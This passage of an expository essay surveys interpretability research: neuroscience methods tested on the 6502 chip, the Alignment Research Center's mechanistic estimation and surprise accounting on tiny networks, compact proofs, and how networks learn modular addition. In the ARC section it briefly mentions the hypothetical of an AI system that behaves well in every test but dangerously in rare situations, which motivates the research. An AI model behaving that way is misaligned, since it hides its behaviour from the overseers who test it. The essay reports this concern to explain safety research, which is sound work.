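Neuroscientists also draw tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with something such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on as a neuron firing, and plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They displayed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none of the five directly helped set the pixel's brightness.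 The tuning probably arose because different stages of the game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is doing. Likewise, a researcher who finds that an activation in a language model varies with some property of the text has to show separately that the model uses that information.

To study correlations, they looked at which of 64 transistors switched on together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, but the patterns across all 64 were very different from those in shuffled data, which showed what independent transistors would produce. Recordings from brains have the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation. It isn't much of a clue to how neurons interact, though neuroscientists often take it as one, because transistors also produce it and they interact in a very simple way.

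Averaging the activity over areas of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

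The last method, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors. It approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals. Over 100,000 time steps, the recording contains 351 million values. With six shared signals, the summary takes 600,000 numbers for the signals and 21,060 for the weights, so it is more than 500 times smaller. Jonas and Kording compared these six signals with 25 that they knew the chip contained. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct and important, but they don't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds. The researchers had also chosen six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. They could name the signals only because they had a list of known signals to compare them with, and nobody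 has such a list for a brain.

### Whether the test was fair

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they'd had the same idea years before, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the 6502, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Brain circuits change as we learn, and when one fails another can often take over. A chip can run any program, but in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware".

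His point about software is a good one. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and the researchers analysed only the chip that runs it, so they could not have found those instructions. But the adder and the registers are in the hardware, and the methods didn't reveal those either. The brain's backup circuits make the methods less useful, because disabling one part is less informative when another can replace it. Language models are more like brains than like chips in that nobody designed the procedures that training produces.

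Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip isn't comparable to decades of work by a whole field that develops its own tools and theories. That is fair, and Jonas and Kording blamed the approaches then in use rather than neuroscientists' abilities. Lewicki agreed with them that more data would not be enough. He said astronomers had long catalogued how the planets move before Kepler found the laws of their motion and Newton explained those laws with gravity.

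Better experiments were possible. The simulation covered only three games starting up, with nobody playing, so many of the chip's functions may never have appeared in the recordings. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single operation while disabling parts of it, or searching specifically for an adder. Both require a researcher to already have some idea of what the chip computes. Engineers who had such an idea did learn from the same reconstruction. Steil's talk *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU* describes their new insights into the chip, including its "illegal" opcodes, which are instruction codes outside the official set.

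### Later attempts

Kording returned to the chip five years later in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). He and Wang disturbed each transistor that behaved distinctively, at hundreds of different moments, and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. Influence was rare, appearing in only about 300 of 36,000 pairs in one stretch. They then trained a transformer on recordings from one half of the chip, labelled with these results, and used it to identify influences in the other half from undisturbed recordings alone.

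Average precision is 1 if a method ranks every real influence above every other pair, and would be about 0.01 for random guesses in that stretch. By this measure, the transformer averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, and no standard method exceeded 0.13. It did about as well on the other two games, which weren't in its training data. This is a large improvement, but it depends on a great many labelled experiments. The result is a list of which transistor affects which, and it doesn't identify modules or functions. Even that list changes from moment to moment. Disturbing transistor 452, which has a route to the clock line, affected many others at one moment and only a few at another, although the wiring was the same.

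Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show more precisely why removing one part at a time misleads. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the network's score, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single removal. Neuron 0 stands for the action of doing nothing. One of the network's inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, it overwhelms the other actions and the player freezes. The player didn't freeze when the researchers also removed the input, or when they removed the whole neuron.

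They could detect this by removing parts in many combinations and averaging each part's effect across them, a measure called the Shapley value. By that measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. The measure shows how much a part contributes but not how, so they still had to follow the neurons' activity to find out why the player froze.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* (2021) addresses this challenge in a real brain, using a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. It explains the circuit as a ring attractor, in which the position of a patch of activity around a ring represents the direction. The explanation came from working out the effective wiring and then finding connection strengths that reproduced the circuit's behaviour. The circuit was small, and researchers already knew what it was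 for.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and compact descriptions

The chip had an explanation to find, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that people can always expect one for a trained neural network. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that recognises objects, and students learn to understand those lines. But nobody understands the trained network, with its millions of parameters. They think meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description, and a network that does something complicated may not have one.

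Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. A rough count for Go, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each, gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, although people have long tried to explain the game in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think any short list of rules for Go would leave out many others that improve play. They expect broadly capable systems to be even harder to compress than Go, because so much of the information they need is arbitrary, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

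The number of possible games is weak evidence for this. For example, two players might take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap of 10,000, with whoever takes the last counter winning. There are more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways to play, far more than Lillicrap and Kording's estimate for Go, yet the only rule a player needs is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. The failure of the instruction books and attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs are better evidence. When they wrote, researchers could not readily get these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and even the smaller versions were unreadable.

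They also reject Marr's comparison with a gas. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each cell in a brain may be unique and still affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. They therefore recommend studying how brains and networks learn, since the rules of learning may be compact even if the results aren't.

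A compact description is not enough for understanding. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as faithful summary. It proposes measuring how well a system is understood partly by compression, so that merely storing a simulation of the system doesn't count. The 6502's wiring list is much shorter than the recordings and can regenerate all of them, and the six-signal summary is also compact, but neither explains how the chip adds.

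The answer to any one question about a system must be short enough for a person to follow, but a description of the whole system can be long. A full account of the 6502, down to the last transistor, would be longer than its wiring list. Engineers can still understand the chip because the account divides into modules with simple jobs, and someone who wants to know why a sum came out wrong can ignore the instruction decoder. A system can also be understood even if it contains many arbitrary facts. It's easy to explain how to look something up in an encyclopedia, though nobody can compress its contents into three rules. Similarly, a language model's knowledge of balloons might be incompressible even if the procedure that retrieves it is simple.

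Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that nobody familiar with the available methods would say those methods gave a good understanding of an early language model such as GPT-2. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, was more hopeful, and thought it reasonable to expect that a network could be described more briefly than by listing all its weights and activations. Lindsay recommended trained networks over the chip for testing neuroscience's methods, partly because researchers don't know in advance how the networks work and so can't read that knowledge into their results. Researchers can check a method by using it to form a hypothesis, acting on that hypothesis in a new experiment, and seeing whether the predicted change occurs.

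The experiment on grammatical number that Millière and Buckner cite passes a simple version of this check, but it accounts for only a small part of one behaviour. Interpretability results like this weaken the case for pessimism about explaining particular behaviours, but they don't show that a whole language model has a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that people might one day understand a trained network, and that if people couldn't, a future artificial intelligence might.

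## A 10-parameter network that is explained and a 432-parameter one that is not

Lillicrap and Kording had networks with millions of parameters in mind. Much smaller ones give a better idea of what a complete explanation involves, because people can finish explaining some of them. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a group that hopes to tell from a model's internals whether it would ever behave dangerously. The largest network in the collection that the Center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into one with 432 and did not fully understand it. A record of one run of that network contains only 160 activations and ten logits, so the size of the record isn't the difficulty.

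### A network that subtracts

Training taught these networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list (3, 1), the right answer is the second position, since 1 is the second-largest of the two. The network reads one number at a time and updates a short list of activations, called the hidden state, after each. Three equations describe everything it does with the numbers x₀ to xₙ₋₁:

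h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

logits = C hₙ

Here hₜ is the hidden state after t numbers, with one activation for each neuron. The parameters are the entries of A, b and C. The network multiplies the new number by b and the previous hidden state by A, adds the results, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last number, it multiplies the hidden state by C to get one logit for each position in the list, and the position with the highest logit is the answer.

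One of the networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so A has four entries, b has two and C has four, which makes ten parameters. After analysing the trained version, the researchers wrote weights by hand that always give the right answer. In their version, b is (1, −1), the rows of A are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of C are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The hidden state starts at zero, so for the input (3, 1) the first step gives 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). In the second step, A turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3). Adding 1 × (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), and ReLU turns that into (0, 2). C then gives logits of 0 − 2 = −2 and −0 + 2 = 2. The second position has the higher logit, which is correct.

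The same steps with any two numbers give the logits x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. So for every possible input, the network subtracts each number from the other, and the smaller number's position gets the positive result.

### Why the trained version sometimes fails

The trained network is almost the same as the hand-built one, but it gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong. The researchers rescaled its neurons, without changing any output, so that b became (1, −1). The other eight weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes.

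These differences usually don't matter. When the two numbers are far apart, only one neuron is above zero after the second step, and it pushes the output toward the correct position. When they are close together, both neurons are above zero and push toward different positions, so the answer depends on which push is stronger. The second logit minus the first is then a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. The sign would always be correct if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but training made them equal only to within about one part in 2,048.

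Suppose a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 1.0005. For the input (3.01, 3), the difference is 3.01 − 3.0015, which is positive, so the network correctly picks the second position. For (3.001, 3), the difference is 3.001 − 3.0015, which is negative, so the network wrongly picks the first.

This also gives the error rate. The researchers test the network on pairs of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so if each pair is plotted as a point on a plane, all directions from the centre are equally likely. The pairs the network gets wrong lie in two wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle, or about one part in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate the researchers measured.

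### Explanations as estimates

The Alignment Research Center bases its notion of explanation on calculations like this one. In its view, explaining why a network performs well means deducing an estimate of its performance from its structure. The Center calls this a mechanistic estimate. Running the network on 100,000 random pairs and counting the errors also gives an estimate, but it doesn't show why the errors occur.

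Mechanistic estimates can be very poor. A network that picks one of ten positions might be right 10 per cent of the time by chance, so 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. The estimate improves as the researcher takes more of the network's structure into account.

The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, gives the usual rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this rule is. In its example, a network has twenty yes-or-no inputs, and so about a million possible input patterns, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries a hundred patterns and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average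 is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would move only from 0 to 0.0001, because the hundred results count only for the patterns tested. Raising it further would require a structural reason why the output should always be 1.

This would be a foolish way to reason in most of life, but the Center is concerned with an AI system that behaves well in every test and badly in rare situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide. Deduction also makes it possible to estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the disaster is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding it by trial would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all,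 and multiply the results.

### Scoring an estimate against random sampling

The Center scores mechanistic estimates in two ways, and the simpler one compares an estimate's error with the computing it takes. The baseline is random sampling, where the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the outputs divided by the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. The Center conjectures that for any network, given a suitable description of its structure, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

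For the ten-parameter network, deduction is far more efficient than sampling. A handful of arithmetic operations gave the accuracy to within one part in 13,000, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. But sampling is hard to improve on for larger networks. The 432-parameter network is right on 95.3 per cent of lists. Running it on ten thousand random lists measures that to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

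This score has a loophole because an unrestricted description of the network's structure could simply contain the answer. The Center therefore requires a method to do well on average over many related questions. For the 432-parameter network, a researcher can change the accuracy by adding random noise to the weights, then check whether the method predicts the new accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

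The Center's other score measures how much of a network's success is still a coincidence after the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of ten. An explanation is itself surprising to the extent that it relies on things that just happened to work out.

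The Center's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input patterns. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. A fuller explanation is that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Checking the gates to establish this brings the explanation's length to 23 bits and reduces the remaining surprise to zero.

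The ten-parameter network costs about 40 bits:

| What the researchers checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each entry of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in each of the four regions where one neuron is above zero | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹, in each of the two regions where both neurons are above zero | 22 |
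| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise, because it works for any weights. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains afterwards.

The Center considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random candidates takes ten bits. The researchers did not measure how many bits training used here, but they think 40 is plausible because making a₀ and a₁ nearly equal probably took some optimisation.

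The count also depends on choices about what to include. The four comparisons in the middle row seem redundant, since in each of those regions the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one entry of A, which the researchers had already compared with 1. Without them the total would be 36. In the circuit example, specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if the alternatives were AND and OR. Someone who allowed for all sixteen possible two-input gates would need four bits.

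The score still treats memorised facts sensibly. A table of the facts is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated ones, as long as no other explanation has a lower total. If the facts follow a rule and the network uses it, an explanation that includes the rule will usually have a lower total than the table.

### What researchers know about the larger network

The researchers explained the ten-parameter network by going through its six regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so this method soon becomes infeasible. In the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and reads three numbers, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate of its accuracy, 98.5 per cent, takes roughly as much computation as sampling.

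The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, one per step. Each neuron is either zero or positive at each step, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, although many can never occur. Explaining the network by checking even a tiny fraction of these patterns would take far more bits than the weights contain. The researchers instead looked for groups of neurons with recognisable functions.

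They found that neurons 2 and 4 have almost no incoming connections from the other 14. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives simple rules. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the previous values of neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that same sum, or zero if the result is negative. Neurons 6 and 7 take their input from this pair. With the rounded weights, a list beginning 4, 6, 1 gives these values:

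| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest, which is 6 − 1 = 5 in the last row. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest, so without the 6 it gives 4 − 1 = 3. Neuron 1 similarly leaves out the number two places before the latest. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

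Neuron 2 is a decent candidate for a state with content, because it carries information that the network uses and it can arguably be wrong. ReLU keeps its value from falling below zero, so it stays at zero if all the numbers so far are negative. That is an error if training gave the neuron the function of tracking the largest number. Anyone who accepts these conditions but finds it absurd to say that a 432-parameter network thinks must mean something more demanding by "thinks".

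The Alignment Research Center used the same idea to build by hand a network that computes the maximum of the ten numbers with each one left out in turn. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but it has 22 neurons, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be doing the same thing. The researchers can describe roughly what five of the trained network's neurons do. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many other neurons. The rounding also introduces errors, which grow in neurons that depend on earlier ones. The researchers call their explanation incomplete mainly because they can't use it to estimate the network's accuracy. They can't explain why the network is right on 95.3 per cent of lists rather than 80 or 99.

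### Attempts since January 2026

The Center challenged others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. Two readers soon posted partial analyses. One reproduced about 99 per cent of the variation in four neurons from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. That reader had not yet studied ten of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. The other found that the network encodes the answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. Much of this analysis came from watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the patterns from the weights.

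The challenge still appears to be open. No post on the Alignment Research Center's blog up to late September 2026 reports a solution. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". The contest it announced has at least $100,000 in prizes, but it is about networks with random weights, so winning it would not meet the challenge.

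The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It starts by assuming that activations follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from one. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the method doesn't yet handle those. Success with random networks is also only a first step because training creates the procedures that people want explained.

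The Center had hoped that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, which is a stronger claim than its matching principle. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger claim is false in general, although it holds for several kinds of problem. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The result does not refute the matching principle, which remains unproven.

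### Understanding as a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured understanding differently, by how much it shortens a proof that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of lists.

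There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on every one and count the right answers. This proves the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to check it, and by that measure this is the longest proof they considered.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weight. In a list containing 40 and 37, the larger number gets about 40 times as much weight as the smaller, so the output is almost entirely 40.

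One proof uses the fact that attention averages over its inputs. For example, the network must be right on the list 9, 4, 7, 2 if it is right on every list of four that ends in 2, has 9 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 4 or 7. So the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and assume the worst case for whatever that finding leaves out.

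| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the finding about size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column gives their measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained, which is the number of values that someone would still have to find by observation. Running the network on every list leaves all 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million lists, or 2³⁰ values. The shorter proofs generally leave fewer. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

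The first shortcut takes about four million times less arithmetic and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts quickly weaken the guarantee. One of the fast proofs guaranteed only about three right answers in a million, for networks that are nearly always right. A proof has to allow for the worst way small unexplained errors could combine. In practice they mostly don't combine that way, but nobody had a short proof of this. Gross and colleagues expect the same problem in larger networks.

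The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that a network has no hidden structure until someone points some out, just as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. Using this approach on the same kind of network, it estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did. But such an estimate comes with no guarantee, and a new discovery about the network can overturn it.

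### What people want from an explanation

Neither measure requires human understanding. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation in the Alignment Research Center's sense could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would read it. The Center doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its aims. A reliable number may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model will ever do something disastrous, but someone who asks why the model does what it does would be left with an explanation as unreadable as the network.

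*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a goal closer to what that person wants: circuits that someone can often understand fully with a day's work. It also notes that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits researchers have isolated, so a readable account of one circuit can easily give the false impression that the rest of the model is equally clear.

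Having to predict a network's accuracy from a description of how it works can reveal that the description is incomplete. The description of the 432-parameter network as keeping track of the largest numbers with some left out is true as far as it goes. But the network gets about one list in 21 wrong, and the description doesn't identify those lists or explain why the network fails on them.

A correct prediction of a network's accuracy may not explain its individual answers. In the ten-parameter network, the same reasoning gives the error rate and explains why the network gets (3.001, 3) wrong but (3.01, 3) right, because it describes what the network does with each pair of numbers. Running every list through one of Gross and colleagues' transformers gives its exact accuracy but doesn't explain why it got a particular list wrong.

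## One addition network with several possible explanations

Researchers could not explain the network with 432 parameters, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already explained one about five hundred times larger fairly completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they worked out how this small transformer adds two numbers. Other researchers then found networks that compute the same sums differently, argued over whether the difference matters, and showed that thousands of explanations can fit one network.

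### Adding numbers on a circle

The transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in the feed-forward step. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly too.

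A clock adds modulo 12: three hours after ten o'clock, it is one o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network has no operation for adding angles, but it can multiply and add activations, and two identities from school trigonometry make that enough:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

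The embedding therefore represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. For 10 and 3 on the clock, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.866 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then scores every possible answer z with a third identity:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

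The answer 1 scores 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible value. Its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles. On these, going from one number to the next means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. The network adds the scores from all five. If they counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and an answer off by one would get about −2.

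Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. The embedding consisted almost entirely of six waves, and the rest of the network used five of them. This finding gave the researchers predictions to test, which Jonas and Kording lacked when they disabled transistors one by one. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, the network's loss rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation leaves out were making the network slightly worse.

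The explanation also showed how the network had learned. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the answers to its training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the circular procedure formed alongside them, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy on new pairs rose only when training, which penalised large parameters, removed the memorised answers. The network's answers to the training pairs stayed correct while it changed from something like Block's lookup table to a general method.

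### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this procedure the clock and checked whether similar networks also learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had fixed attention weights that treated the two numbers equally. Typical networks of both kinds put the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but those with fixed attention didn't add the angles.

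They averaged the two points instead. On a clock face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both come to 1, which is at 30°. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is inside the circle at half that angle, 15°, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and each other total has its own line. The network can therefore get the total by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the procedure its name. The pizza procedure requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, while the clock procedure requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can provide.

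The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10. There are no exact opposites among 59 numbers, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre and get weak scores. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. One network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

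The researchers used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. The clock's score for an answer is cos(x + y − z). The pizza multiplies this by |cos((x − y)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. The researchers therefore measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the numbers. They also measured whether a logit responds the same way to a small change in either input, as it should if the network averages them.

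| Measure | Network with ordinary attention (clock) | Network with fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance of the difference between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the responses to the two inputs (at most 1) | 0.33 | 0.99 |

These networks all gave correct answers, so their answers could not have distinguished them. Even a fairly good fit to the logits would have been misleading. For single circles isolated in the pizza network, the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the logits, while the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75 per cent might have passed for decent support for the clock formula.

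Some networks seemed to combine the two procedures, and others used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly had arranged the numbers on circles. The rest arranged them on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### One procedure or two

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

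A network adding modulo 113 can't use exact remainders in this way, because 113 is prime. Instead, each neuron is active only when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that neuron's circle. The circles arrange the numbers differently, so only the right answer closely matches the active neurons on every circle. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers. Their theory also predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained on a wide range of moduli matched this prediction.

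The earlier distinction between clock and pizza still holds, but whether it matters depends on the question. The shared description is enough to predict how many circles a network will learn for a larger modulus. To predict which sums a network would get wrong with only one circle, we need to know which version it uses.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo 113 turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Earlier work had found waves of many frequencies in the networks' activations, which suggested a less interpretable procedure than the one for addition. The new analysis replaces the ordinary Fourier transform with one suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remain.

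A smaller modulus, 7, shows how multiplication can be done by addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, write them as 3² and 3³, then add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so a network can add the exponents on a circle. The multiplication network's activations had looked disorderly because researchers had described them in terms that suit addition.

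### Thousands of accounts of one small network

In these cases, further work either distinguished the candidate explanations or reconciled them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee that researchers can do this. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search its possible explanations by computer.

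There is more than one way to compute exclusive or. One procedure checks whether at least one input is true, then rules out the case where both are. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is, and accepts either case. The two procedures always give the same answer but produce different intermediate results, so the explanation of the answer depends on which procedure was used.

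The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute exclusive or when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that stands for true and a range that stands for false. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. To count as a perfect match, an intervention on those neurons had to change the output exactly as the procedure predicted. This search produced another 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

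The median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

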